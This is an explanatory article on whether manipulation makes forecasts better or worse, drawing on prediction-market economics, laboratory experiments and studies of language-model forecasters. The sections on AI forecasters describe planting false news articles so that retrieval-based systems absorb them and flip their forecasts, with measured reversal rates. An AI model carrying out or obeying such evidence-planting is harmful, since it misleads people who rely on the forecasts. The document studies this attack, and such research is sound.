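# Does manipulation improve or degrade forecasts? Evidence from prediction markets and AI forecasters

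## What manipulation is and how its effect on a forecast is measured

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out according to a future event, such as an election result, so they can read a contract's price as a probability. AI forecasters, which are built on language models (the programs behind chatbots), search for news and return a probability or a predicted value. Both kinds of forecast can influence decisions, so some people have a reason to interfere with them. A manipulator is someone who acts to move a forecast for a reason other than having better information about the event. For example, a campaign might want its candidate to look like a winner, or a company might want a new law to look likely to fail.

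Some economists who study prediction markets expect manipulation to improve forecasts, though most people would expect it to make them worse. Robin Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* responds to Matt Yglasias, who had argued that coal and oil interests would gladly lose money in a market on climate change if a distorted price helped them defeat clean-energy laws. Hanson replied that such a market should become more accurate as traders learn that more rich interests want to manipulate it, because manipulators make bad bets, which attract people who will do research to profit from them. An AI forecaster takes no bets, so it is far from obvious that this argument applies to AI forecasts.

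### The Policy Analysis Market

Fear of manipulation helped end a well-known attempt to use a prediction market in the US government. In 2001 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began funding work on such markets, and one project became the Policy Analysis Market. Hanson, who worked on the project, describes the plan in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in eight nations, quarter by quarter. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. A hundred testers were to start on September 1, 2003 with only $100 each, and single bets were limited to a few tens of dollars.

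On July 28, 2003, Senators Byron Dorgan and Ron Wyden attacked the project. In a letter quoted in Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD’s Terrorism Futures Market* (2003), they pointed out that DARPA would not know who the traders were. They wrote that terrorists might join in to profit from their own attacks, or to bet against them and so mislead American intelligence. DARPA pulled out the next day. Its notice, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), listed a few unsolved problems, including whether adversaries could manipulate the market.

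Manipulation was not the only issue in the dispute. In a letter to the editor that August, *The Pentagon's Ill-Conceived Market* (2003), Dorgan wrote that he also found it disgusting for a government to promote wagers on assassinations and soldiers' deaths. The Senate had already voted to end funding for the DARPA office in charge of the market because of privacy concerns about a different project. Hanson maintains that the senators were wrong to say the market would take bets on individual terrorist attacks, though he notes that a sample screen on its website showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as examples.

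The senators' letter conflated two fears that involve opposite effects on the price. A terrorist who bets on an attack he is planning moves the price towards the truth, because he has real information, though paying him would be repellent. One who bets against his own attack to make it look unlikely moves the price away from the truth. Only the second is a manipulator in the sense defined above, although according to the Los Angeles Times (2003), the senators' charge of manipulation also covered the terrorist seeking a profit.

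### What a price means and what a push costs

*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) describes the simplest contract, which pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose it trades at 40 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 50% chance expects to collect 50 cents on average and has a reason to buy, while someone who thinks it has a 30% chance has a reason to sell. Buying and selling balance at 40 cents, so an observer can read the price as a 40% probability. This assumes that traders care about their average gain and not about risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that assumption reasonable for small stakes, but warn that it can fail when the event would also change traders' wealth outside the market.

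The DARPA affair led an offshore exchange to list a contract that would pay $100 if John Poindexter, the DARPA official whose office ran the programme, was out by the end of August 2003. Early trading put the chance at about 40%. On July 31, reports citing Pentagon insiders predicted his resignation, and the price jumped to around $80 within minutes. It fell back towards $50 during August, then closed at $96 on the day he issued his resignation letter. Those moves followed news, but a price push, meaning a trade made to move the price and not based on information about the event, can produce exactly the same price changes.

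Suppose the $1 contract from the earlier example trades at 40 cents and 40% is the right probability. A manipulator who wants to raise the price to 60 cents buys 1,000 contracts. The price climbs as she buys, so she pays 50 cents on average, or $500 in all. If the event does not happen, her contracts are worthless and the people who sold them to her keep the $500. If it does happen, she collects $1,000, for a profit of $500. Since she has only a 40% chance of winning, she loses $100 on average.

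That $100 attracts opposing traders, who profit by betting against a price they think is wrong. While the price is at 60 cents, each further contract they sell earns them 20 cents on average, and their selling pushes the price back down unless she keeps buying. The cost of the push depends on the market's liquidity, which is how much people can trade without moving the price far. If it takes 10,000 contracts to raise the price from 40 to 60 cents, she must stake, and should expect to lose, ten times as much.

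### How an AI forecaster works, and how good it is

*The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical AI forecaster. A language model receives a yes/no question and a date and writes search queries, and a search program fetches articles published before that date. The model rates the articles for relevance and summarises the best ones. It then reasons to a probability several times, and the system reports the median. Larger systems search more. For *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt two of them from published descriptions. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents search and forecast separately. A supervising model then reads all ten forecasts, searches further where they disagree, and overrides their average only when its confidence is high. xAI's system takes the plain average of eight forecasts and has no supervisor. In both systems, the forecasts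 draw on the same news, and no agent earns anything by proving another wrong.

By late 2026 the best of these systems forecast about as well as expert humans. ForecastBench, a running test, compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a July 2026 post from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy. However, the comparison relies on extrapolation because the superforecasters last supplied predictions in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more direct contest, in which ten professionals from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily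 explain. The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still individually ranked above every bot.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it cites an earlier finding that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and complains that nobody has checked whether today's leading systems copy prices in the same way. Whoever is right about parity, an AI forecaster that relies on a market price will pick up any distortion that manipulation causes in that price.

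### Pushing, planting and tampering

The defence against manipulation depends on where the manipulator interferes. A trader who pushes the price changes the forecast directly but leaves the evidence about the event untouched, so anyone who has that evidence can bet the other way and expect to profit.

Planting evidence works by changing what the forecaster believes. A forged poll or false news report can fool traders, but those who see through it can profit from those who don't. With an AI forecaster, the usual tool is a planted article, a false news story published so that the system will find and use it. The person who plants it doesn't have to bet on the event, so they lose no extra money if the story points to the wrong outcome.

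A different kind of manipulation is tampering with the settlement source, the price, report or measurement that decides how a contract pays out. For the Policy Analysis Market, that source would have been the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm whose analysts were to judge afterwards how much instability each nation had suffered. Anyone able to influence that judgement could have turned a losing bet into a winning one. Opposing traders offer little protection against this, because they are paid according to the published figure, not what really happened. A trader who learned of the scheme would do best to bet on the same side as the tamperer.

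### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a single question it is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The manipulator in the example moved the price from 0.40 to 0.60. This worsens the score from 0.16 to 0.36 if the event doesn't happen and improves it from 0.36 to 0.16 if it does. If the true probability is 40%, the push worsens the score on average, from 0.24 to 0.28. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the distance she moved the price. The push would still appear to improve the forecast in 40 cases out of 100, so a single episode is weak evidence about its effect on accuracy. This calculation assumes that the original price was right. If the true probability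 were 70%, the same push would improve the expected score from 0.30 to 0.22.

Manipulation can improve a forecast. The strongest forecaster in Lu and Zhang's tests gave "yes" an average probability of 39% on a set of questions, but only 15% of them resolved "yes". False articles arguing for "no" slightly improved its Brier score, from 0.184 to 0.177.

Scorers take the outcome y in the Brier score from the official result, so the score does not detect tampering with that result. If traders anticipated the tampering, the market price will score very well even though it was wrong about what actually happened.

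Work on AI forecasters also uses two cruder measures. One is the share of forecasts that get the direction right, meaning they fall on the correct side of 50% or correctly predict whether a share price will rise or fall. This measure treats 51% and 99% as the same answer. The other is the reversal rate, which is the share of forecasts opposed to the manipulator's direction that switch to it after the manipulation. If 60 out of 100 forecasts opposed her direction and 45 of those switched, the reversal rate is 75%; the 40 that already agreed are excluded. The reversal rate doesn't measure whether the new forecasts are better. It also needs a baseline, because language models give somewhat different answers each time they run. Zhang and Stadie found a reversal rate of 17% for stock forecasts when they ran their forecaster again without a false article.

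So a study can show that the price moved, that the manipulator lost money, or that the forecast got worse without showing the other two. The table follows the same $500 push to the end, assuming the manipulator keeps her contracts.

| What happens after the push | Final price | Manipulator's result | Brier score of the final price, against no push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price stays up, event does not happen | 60 cents | Loses $500 | Worse by 0.20 |
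| Price stays up, event happens | 60 cents | Gains $500 | Better by 0.20 |
| Opposing traders restore the price, event does not happen | 40 cents | Loses $500 | No change |
| Opposing traders restore the price, event happens | 40 cents | Gains $500 | No change |

Manipulation can succeed even if the manipulator loses money. The polluters in Yglesias's example expected to lose their bets and considered the money a lobbying expense.

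### Average effects and single cases

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson separates the effect of manipulation *ex post* from its effect *ex ante*. The ex post effect is the effect in a single case, with everyone else's actions held constant. Hanson accepts that in such a case, the more a manipulator buys, the higher the price goes, provided that other traders suspect she may know something. The ex ante effect is an average over everything a manipulator might want and everything anyone might know, and it includes how other traders respond to the chance that she is there. They trade more and do more research because they expect to win her money. Hanson expects this average effect to be favourable, and Hanson and Oprea (2009) derive that result from a formal model in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*. He adds that the theory does not guarantee a favourable effect, since it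 rests on assumptions.

The prospect of manipulation can make forecasts more accurate on average even if manipulation makes one of them worse. In an invented example, traders in ten markets expect no manipulator and do no research, so every price is 20 percentage points from the best available estimate. If the traders instead expect a manipulator, they do the research, and nine of the prices settle 5 points from that estimate. In the tenth market, a manipulator succeeds and leaves the price 25 points off. The average penalty in Brier score falls from 0.04 to under 0.01, but anyone who relied on the tenth market is worse off than before.

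In this example the average improves because people reacted. An average can also hold steady when nobody reacts, if manipulation that happens to push forecasts the right way offsets manipulation that pushes them the wrong way. Zhang and Stadie's stock forecasts had the right direction 48% of the time without a false article and 52% with one, a difference within the noise. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article happened to point the wrong way and rose from 46% to 86% when it happened to point the right way. Nothing had corrected the forecaster, which had become about as accurate as the guesses of whoever wrote the articles.

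## Models of why a manipulator can make market prices more accurate

The main economic argument that manipulators improve prices starts from a model of stock trading without manipulators. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) models how quickly one trader's private information gets into a price and how much that trader can earn from it. Hanson and Oprea added a manipulator to Kyle's model and worked out how she affects the price's accuracy.

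### Kyle's model

Take a contract that pays $1 for every seat a party wins in an election. Before trading starts, everyone expects about 50 seats, with a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100). The simplest version of Kyle's model has one round of trading. An informed trader knows how many seats the party will win. Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the election. Market makers set the price and take the other side of everyone's orders.

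The informed trader and the noise traders place their orders at the same time, before they know the price. The market makers see only the total. If the total is 12 contracts bought, they can't tell whether the informed trader bought 12 or the noise traders did. They set the price at their best estimate of the number of seats, given that total, so on average they neither gain nor lose. Kyle justifies this by saying that market makers compete with each other until their profits disappear.

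Let v be the number of seats, x the informed trader's order and u the noise traders' combined order. The price is then

p = 50 + λ(x + u)

where λ (lambda) is the amount by which the price rises for each contract bought. A low λ means a liquid market. Since u is zero on average, the informed trader expects a profit of (v − 50 − λx)x. Each extra contract raises the price he pays for all of them, so he holds back, and he does best by ordering x = (v − 50)/(2λ). The market makers choose λ according to how much of the total usually comes from him. Write Sv for the standard deviation of the number of seats and Su for the standard deviation of the noise orders. Kyle shows that only one pair of linear rules fits together. The informed trader buys Su/Sv contracts for every seat above 50 (and sells as many for every seat below), and λ equals Sv/(2Su).

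Suppose Su is 10 contracts. The informed trader then buys one contract for each seat above the expected 50, and each contract raises the price by 50 cents. If the party is going to win 60 seats, he buys 10 contracts, the price rises on average to $55, halfway to its true value, and he makes an average of $50. For someone who sees the price after trading, the variance of the number of seats also falls by half, from 100 to 50. If a forecaster uses the available information correctly, this remaining variance equals the forecast's average squared error, which is what the Brier score measures for yes/no questions.

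If the noise doubles, so that Su is 20, a given order is less informative, and the market makers halve λ to 25 cents. The informed trader then buys 20 contracts instead of 10. The price still rises to $55 on average, the remaining variance is still 50, and his profit doubles to $100. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3* that the extra noise hides more, but the informed trader also trades more, and the two effects cancel exactly. In Kyle's model, then, extra noise trading makes information more valuable but doesn't make prices less accurate, provided that everyone knows about the extra noise.

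Kyle also models trading over many rounds. The informed trader then trades on his information gradually, and in the limit where trading is continuous, the final price reflects all of it.

Some evidence suggests that traders in real prediction markets divide into Kyle's two groups. Bossaerts, Yadav and colleagues (2022), in *Price Formation in Field Prediction Markets*, studied markets on geopolitical and financial questions that ran for a year and a half and paid participants about £70,000. They looked for people who traded as an informed trader should, selling when the price had risen above the level where they last left it and buying when it had fallen below. These people's trades made prices better at separating events that happened from events that didn't, and their larger trades helped more. Everyone else's trades made prices worse on the same measure, as random orders would. The researchers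 also found this pattern in markets on whether scientific experiments would replicate. But whether a person traded like an informed trader varied from market to market. The person who met the test most often did so in 64 markets and failed it in 42 others.

### Adding a manipulator

In Hanson and Oprea's model, the manipulator cares about money, like the other traders, but also wants the price to be close to a target. Her dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the price and the target, so missing by 10 seats is four times as bad as missing by 5. The other traders don't know her target, only its average and how much it varies.

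Hanson and Oprea found that the average target has no effect on prices. Suppose everyone expects the party's campaign to buy 30 contracts to make its prospects look better. The market makers subtract 30 from the total before drawing conclusions from it. The price doesn't move if the campaign buys its 30 contracts, but it falls if the campaign buys none, because the total then looks 30 short. The campaign therefore has to buy 30 contracts just to keep the price where it would have been if nobody had suspected it.

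The algebra is short if the manipulator has no information of her own. (This is a simplified version in Kyle's notation, and Hanson and Oprea's model is more general.) Let T be her target, M the average target that others expect, and k the weight she puts on the squared gap, compared with a dollar of trading losses. Her best order differs from the one the market makers expect by

k(T − M)/(1 + kλ)

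and only this difference moves the price. Since T equals M on average, the difference is zero on average, however high M may be. A campaign that everyone knows to be desperate gets no more from the market, on average, than one that everyone knows to be mildly hopeful.

The manipulator sometimes wants a higher price than others expect and sometimes a lower one, and market makers can't distinguish her unexpected orders from random ones. The more her target price varies, the more noise she adds to the market. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, Hanson describes manipulators as essentially noise traders, because their trades are uncorrelated with information about the contract's value.

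A commenter on that post asked why other traders don't neutralise genuine insiders in the same way. In Kyle's model they partly do. Market makers discount every order because it might be noise, so the informed trader's knowledge moves the price only halfway to the true value. When there is more noise, they discount each order more heavily, and the informed trader compensates by ordering more.

In the models so far, the improvement comes from the extra research that the manipulator's presence encourages, not from her own trades. More noise makes information more profitable, so traders have more reason to gather it. *Flexible Information Acquisition in the Kyle Model* (Viswanathan and Xing, 2026) reaches a consistent result in a different way. Its single informed trader chooses how much to learn, at a cost, and when there is less noise trading, he learns less and has less to gain from trading.

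Hanson and Oprea worded their result more cautiously in the published article. The announcement of Hanson and Oprea (2004), *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy*, states that a more variable target increases accuracy, while the published abstract states that it "can increase" accuracy. Economists still cite the result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), which is about tampering with settlement sources, lists it among the reasons many researchers think manipulation need not harm accuracy.

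### An example with paid research

The following illustration extends Kyle's model to several informed traders. The numbers are not Hanson and Oprea's. Anyone can pay $20 to learn how many seats the party will win, and n people do so. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the formulas for this case. Writing Vv for the variance of the number of seats, the variance that remains after trading is

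Vv/(n + 1)

and each informed trader earns, on average,

SvSu/(√n(n + 1)).

Having more traders who are informed makes the price more accurate, even though they all know the same fact. If only one trader knows it, he limits his buying to keep the price low. When several know it, each would lose trades to the others by buying less, so together they push the price closer to the truth.

As before, Vv is 100 and Su is 10. One informed trader would earn $50, two would earn $23.57 each, and three $14.43 each. Since research costs $20, two people pay for it and a third stays out. The remaining variance is 33.3, so the typical error is 5.8 seats.

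A manipulator now adds surprise orders with a variance of 300. This raises the total noise variance from 100 to 400, so Su doubles to 20. Two informed traders would now earn $47.14 each, three would earn $28.87 each, and four would earn $20 each, just enough to cover their costs. If people are free to enter, four informed traders will therefore participate, and the remaining variance falls to 20. If nobody else can enter but everyone adjusts to the extra noise, the remaining variance stays at 33.3.

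In the worst case, nobody enters and nobody adjusts. The market makers still raise the price by 47 cents per contract, and the two informed traders place the same orders as before. The price still reflects two thirds of the informed traders' knowledge, and the missing third contributes 11.1 to the average squared error. But the noise now contributes 88.9, four times the previous 22.2. The total is 100, the same error as ignoring the market and always forecasting 50 seats.

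| Case | Informed traders | Remaining variance (average squared error) | Typical error | Manipulator's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 2 | 33.3 | 5.8 seats | – |
| Manipulator, others can enter | 4 | 20 | 4.5 seats | $60 |
| Manipulator, no entry, everyone adjusts | 2 | 33.3 | 5.8 seats | $71 |
| Manipulator, nobody enters or adjusts | 2 | 100 | 10 seats | $141 |

The losses in the last column follow from the same equations. When entry is open, the four informed traders spend a total of $80 on research. The manipulator's losses cover $60 of this, and the noise traders' losses cover the other $20, down from $47 before she arrived. She loses the most money in the case where she reduces accuracy the most, because the market makers there overreact to her orders and she trades at worse prices. A manipulator's heavy losses are therefore poor evidence that the forecast stayed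 accurate.

Even with four informed traders, a surprise order of more than about 25 contracts from the manipulator leaves that market with a larger expected error than it would have had without her. If her orders follow a normal distribution, this happens about one time in seven. Accuracy still improves on average because her orders are usually smaller.

In this example, the manipulator still makes the price more accurate if research doesn't reveal the exact answer. Suppose that each researcher's estimate has an independent error with a variance of 100, as large as the original uncertainty about the result. By Dridi and Germain's formulas, two people still pay for research without the manipulator and four do so with her, which reduces the remaining variance from 60 to 43. In both cases, the price is much less accurate than it would be with exact research.

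### What has to be true for this to work

The gap between 20 and 100 comes entirely from how other people respond. The favourable result requires them to suspect manipulation, be able to profit from it, have enough money to trade on what they know, and be able to find information that isn't already in the price.

In Kyle's model, the informed traders order before they see the price, so they can't wait for a manipulator to move it and then bet against the move. They gain from the manipulator only because the market makers expect more noise and respond less to each order. If the market makers suspect nothing, the two informed traders still expect $23.57 each, and nobody has a reason to join them. If the market makers allow for the extra noise but the informed traders don't change their orders, the remaining variance is 66.7.

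Traders in a real market can usually see a price before betting against it, so they don't depend on market makers in quite the same way. But they must still judge whether a price moved because someone manipulated it or because someone had information. In the markets that Bossaerts and colleagues studied, an automatic formula set the prices and treated all orders alike. Such a formula can't discount an order from a likely manipulator, so only the other traders can correct for manipulation.

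Hanson and Oprea assume that the other traders know the average and variance of the manipulator's target, which is much more than a general suspicion of manipulation. Huang and Shoham (2014) object to this assumption in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, writing that it is then not very surprising that traders can cancel the effect of the average. If traders think that a campaign wants the price at 55 when it wants 65, part of the difference ends up in the price every time.

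Profit depends on the rules of the market and on the kind of contract. Fees can exceed what a trader would earn by correcting a small error, and a limit on each person's holdings can stop him before he finishes correcting a large one. He also has to accept risk. When noise doubles in Kyle's model, the informed trader doubles his order without knowing what price he will get, so his possible gains and losses double. Kyle assumes that the trader cares only about his average profit, and remarks that extra noise would no longer be harmless if he disliked risk. In *A Model of Portfolio Delegation and Strategic Trading*, Kyle, Ou-Yang and Wei study a fund manager who decides how much information to gather. They find that more noise trading makes prices more informative if the manager is fairly tolerant of risk and less informative if he is fairly averse to it. The same manipulator could therefore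 make prices more accurate in a market full of well-diversified funds and less accurate in one where individuals are betting their savings.

The informed traders in the example also need a lot of money. If the party is going to win 60 seats, the two original informed traders buy 14 contracts between them. With the manipulator present, the four informed traders have to buy 40. Traders who run out of cash will stop buying before the price reaches what they believe. Bossaerts and colleagues saw something like this in the replication markets, where participants had tighter budgets and moved prices only part of the way towards what they believed.

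Finally, a manipulator can make the price more accurate only if there is useful information for traders to find. Traders can profit by looking through opinion polls, court filings and shipping records. But on some questions the useful facts are secret or do not exist yet, so traders can't get them however large the potential profit. The best result to expect then is the closed-entry case, where the manipulator makes the price no better and no worse.

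### A manipulator who doesn't mind losing

Huang and Shoham study a manipulator who doesn't care about gains and losses in the market. Their example is an assistant professor facing a tenure decision, who wants a market to predict many citations for one of his papers and would pay more than $1 for a contract worth at most $1. In their model, two traders move the price one after the other. An honest trader moves it to the probability that his information supports. The manipulator has no information, so he pretends to have some.

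The manipulator's success depends on what the honest trader believes. If the honest trader knows he is facing a manipulator, he ignores the first move and sets the price by his own information. The manipulator then achieves nothing unless he trades last, when he can leave the price as high as he likes. If the honest trader suspects nothing, the manipulator pretends to have the best possible news, and the honest trader believes him completely.

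In the case in between, the second trader only partly reverses the manipulator's push. Suppose an honest first trader has strong good news one time in ten, which justifies a price of 90 cents, and mildly bad news the rest of the time, which justifies about 46 cents. The starting price is therefore about 50 cents. Suppose also that the first trader has a 20% chance of being a manipulator, who always imitates good news, and that the second trader has no information of his own. In 100 such markets, a push to 90 cents will come from a manipulator 20 times and from an honest trader 8 times, on average. The second trader can't tell which he is facing, so he moves the price back to about 61 cents. The manipulator has raised the price by about 11 cents, but the price also ends at 61 cents when the good news is real and it should be 90. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning is Huang and Shoham's.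 When several kinds of good news are possible, their manipulator varies which kind he imitates, because always claiming the best and rarest news could give him away.

The average price across all 100 markets in this example is still 50 cents, which agrees with Hanson and Oprea. But the number of traders and their information are fixed, so the manipulator hides information and nobody responds by finding more. Unlike Hanson and Oprea, Huang and Shoham don't let others do new research, and in one case the honest trader doesn't suspect manipulation either. The manipulator's indifference to money matters less than it first appears to, because he still fails if the honest trader knows about him and trades after him.

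For the case without suspicion, they also propose capping how far one trade can move the price. A manipulator faking extreme news then needs more turns than an honest trader to finish trading. The operator can close the market when only one trader hasn't finished, assuming that trader is the manipulator. In simulations with two to four traders, this cut the error by as much as 90%. It helped much less when honest traders also tended to have very good news, because the manipulator no longer stood out.

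Some newer models weaken the response in a different way, by letting traders use the price itself as a guide. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a large, biased trader among people who partly follow the market price, and considers how his trades can keep the price away from its proper level. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, likewise predict that later trades will only partly reverse a manipulation, because some traders will have learned from the manipulated price.

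### Prices that change the event

Kyle's model assumes that the price does not affect the number of seats. *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices* (Goldstein and Guembel, 2008) drops this assumption, and the manipulator is then no longer expected to lose money.

In one model, a company is deciding whether to invest in a project. Its manager watches the share price because a speculator in the market may know whether the project is good. Sometimes the speculator knows nothing, but he can then profit by pretending to know. Suppose the project is equally likely to gain $100 million or lose $60 million, so it is worth $20 million on average. The speculator keeps selling borrowed shares. The manager sees the heavy selling, infers that somebody has bad news and cancels the project. The share price falls because it no longer includes the project's $20 million of expected value, and the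 speculator buys back the shares he owes for less than he sold them for.

The uninformed speculator has a second source of profit. The share price partly reflects the chance that an informed speculator will guide the manager to the right decision. The uninformed speculator knows he can't do this, so he knows the shares are overpriced and can profit by selling them. Goldstein and Guembel find that such selling can occur when the project isn't too attractive initially, when its outcome is very uncertain, or when the manager expects to learn a lot from the market. The last condition suggests that this kind of manipulation could become more likely if decision-makers pay more attention to prediction markets.

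This manipulation works only for sellers. A speculator who bought shares and pushed the price up could persuade the manager to invest in a bad project, but the investment would reduce the value of his shares. A yes/no contract on whether the company will invest wouldn't have this safeguard, because it pays according to the decision, not its outcome. A buyer could profit by pushing the price up to induce a bad investment, and a seller by pushing it down to prevent a good one. In both cases the manipulated price would also look like an excellent forecast, because the manager's decision would match it.

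### Informed traders who mislead

All the favourable results rely on informed traders to buy when the price is too low and sell when it is too high. Chakraborty and Yilmaz (2004), in *Informed Manipulation*, show that informed traders may do the opposite for a while. In their model, a contract will turn out to be worth $1 or nothing. A single trader buys or sells one contract at a time over many rounds, and the market makers don't know whether he is informed or trading at random.

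Suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely at the start and the trader knows that the contract is worthless. If he only sells, the price falls towards zero as the market makers infer what he knows. But if they believe that a trader with bad news would never buy, a single purchase, which costs him at most $1, convinces them that he doesn't have bad news. The price then can't fall below 50 cents, and he collects at least that much on every contract he sells. With enough rounds left, buying first is more profitable than only selling, so a trader with bad news would buy, and the market makers' belief can't be right. Chakraborty and Yilmaz prove that when trading goes on for long enough, every equilibrium of their model includes some trading against the trader's own information. His profits rise at the noise traders' expense, and prices become less informative.

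This trader misleads the market to make more money from it, not to change how the price looks to outsiders, so he is the kind of trader a manipulator's losses are supposed to attract. His advantage comes from keeping his information private over many rounds of trading. In Chakraborty and Yilmaz's comparison, he earns more than a series of informed traders who each trade only briefly and therefore buy on good news and sell on bad. How much a manipulator improves a price may therefore depend on whether the traders she attracts have to compete with one another.

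## Laboratory markets with paid manipulators

In the models, a manipulator's effect on the price depends on how other traders respond to her. Economists can observe that response in a laboratory market. They set the asset's value, so they know exactly how far each price is from it. They also decide who gets which information and whom to pay for manipulation, and they can run a similar market without a manipulator for comparison.

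Paid manipulators did little detectable harm to forecasts in the earliest laboratory experiments. In several later ones, they made the forecasts much worse, and some made a trading profit while doing so.

### Traders paid for a high price

Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran the first of these experiments and reported it in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). They held eight sessions with twelve students each, 96 in all. The students traded an asset worth 0, 40 or 100. None of them knew which, but half learned that one of the two wrong values was wrong, and the other half learned the same about the second. If the asset was worth 40, for instance, six traders knew that it wasn't worth 0 and six knew that it wasn't worth 100. Their combined information was enough to identify the value, and the experiment tested whether the price would reflect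 that value.

In four of the sessions, six of the twelve traders earned a bonus that rose with the median price. These manipulators kept their trading profits and bore their losses like everyone else, and the other traders knew that the manipulators wanted a higher price. The manipulators bid higher, but the other traders accepted lower prices (a median of 55, against 60.9), which offset the higher bids. Hanson and his colleagues estimated that the manipulators slightly reduced the squared error of the price, by 88.95 (p = 0.739). If manipulators had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about three times in four.

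This fits Hanson and Oprea's prediction that traders will cancel out a bias they expect, but it is much weaker evidence that the manipulators did no harm. With only four sessions of each kind, the estimate is very imprecise. The p-value implies a standard error of about 270, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 600 in the squared error to a rise of about 430. If the three values are equally likely, ignoring the market and always guessing the average would give a squared error of about 1,690. The manipulators could have added a quarter of that without the experiment detecting it.

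Manipulators also had little accuracy to reduce, because even without them the price rose by only about 0.2 for each extra unit of value. An asset worth 100 therefore traded only about 20 higher than a worthless one. Hanson and his colleagues pointed out that each manipulator also had a reason to let the others raise the price, since all of them gained from the increase no matter who paid for it.

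In Hanson and Oprea's model, manipulators improve prices by prompting extra research. The traders in this experiment couldn't do any research, because the experimenters gave them all their information, and the same is true of the later experiments. These experiments test whether traders can neutralise a manipulator with what they already know, so even a precise finding of no harm would not show that manipulators improve prices.

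### Observers who forecast from the market

Manipulators usually want to move a price to influence the people who will read it. *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) therefore added observers who had no information of their own and had to forecast from what they saw in the market.

Eight traders started each round with 200 units of cash and two tickets, which were equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader received a private clue that was right two times in three. A single clue is weak evidence, but the eight combined can be strong. If six point to 100, the chance that the tickets are worth 100 is 94%. Five observers watched the bids (offers to buy), the asks (offers to sell) and the trades as they came in. They then guessed 0 or 100, and earned 250 units if they were right.

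In half the sessions, four of the eight traders were manipulators. They shared a target of either 0 or 100, and each received a 40-unit bonus for every observer who guessed it, on top of their trading profits. They raised the average price by 7 points when their target was 100, but had no effect when it was 0. Oprea and colleagues found no evidence that the observers became less accurate.

Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, asked whether forecasters could do as well with less trading information. Using records from those same sessions, they showed new students a chart of the prices at which tickets had traded, and only the last bid and ask before the close. They noted that real prediction markets typically showed the public only past prices and volumes.

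A forecast counted as accurate if it matched the best guess from all eight clues. In rounds where seven of the eight clues agreed, the study's estimates imply that people who watched the trading live were right 83% of the time without manipulators and 76% with them. For people who saw only the chart, the figures were 76% and 54%, and the second is statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. Groups of three students who discussed the chart did no better, with 64% right without manipulators and 51% with them.

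The fall from 83% to 76% casts doubt on the original result, because it comes from the same sessions in which Oprea and colleagues found no evidence of harm. Tila and Porter repeat the earlier conclusion in their text, but the fall is statistically significant in their own regression (p = 0.006). Their regression lets the effect of manipulation grow with the strength of the clues, which may be why it detects an effect that the earlier analysis didn't. There were only three sessions of each kind, so neither conclusion is secure, and the experiment doesn't prove that manipulators can't mislead people who watch a market live.

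### Manipulators who know the answer

Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) thought manipulators in earlier experiments had too little reason to try to move prices, so in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* they designed an experiment to favour the manipulator. They modelled him on a terrorist who knows his target, wants the authorities to guard the wrong place and doesn't care how much he loses in the market.

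As before, eight traders received clues that were right two times in three, and traded a share that would be worth 0 or 100. A manipulator joined them in 16 of the 20 three-minute periods. Everyone knew that a manipulator might be present, but not when. Deck and colleagues recruited four manipulators, who took turns, from people who had done well as traders in earlier sessions. The manipulator knew the true value and had 1,200 units of cash, while each ordinary trader had 300, so she held a third of the money in the market. At a price of 50, she could buy or sell 24 shares, compared with six for each of the others. Her pay depended only on how much the forecasters staked on the wrong outcome, not on her trading profits or losses. She earned $12.50 if they staked everything on it and $6.25 if they staked half.

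The forecasters divided 100 units between the two outcomes, under a payment rule that rewarded them for matching their stakes to their beliefs. Their split shows how confident they were, which a simple guess of 0 or 100 does not. Deck and colleagues also ran one session without manipulators and another in which the traders had extra cash, to check that any effect didn't come just from more money in the market. The table gives the correlation of prices and forecasts with the price that all eight clues together would justify, where 1 means they moved exactly in line with it and 0 means they were unrelated to it.

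| Session | Average price | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulator | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| No manipulator, extra cash | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulators, people who had forecast before | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Manipulators, people who had traded before | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Manipulators, newcomers | 0.02 | −0.37 |

When manipulators took part, the price carried no detectable information, and experience didn't make the forecasters accurate. The newcomers' stakes correlated at −0.51 with the true outcome, so they would have done better by reversing their forecasts.

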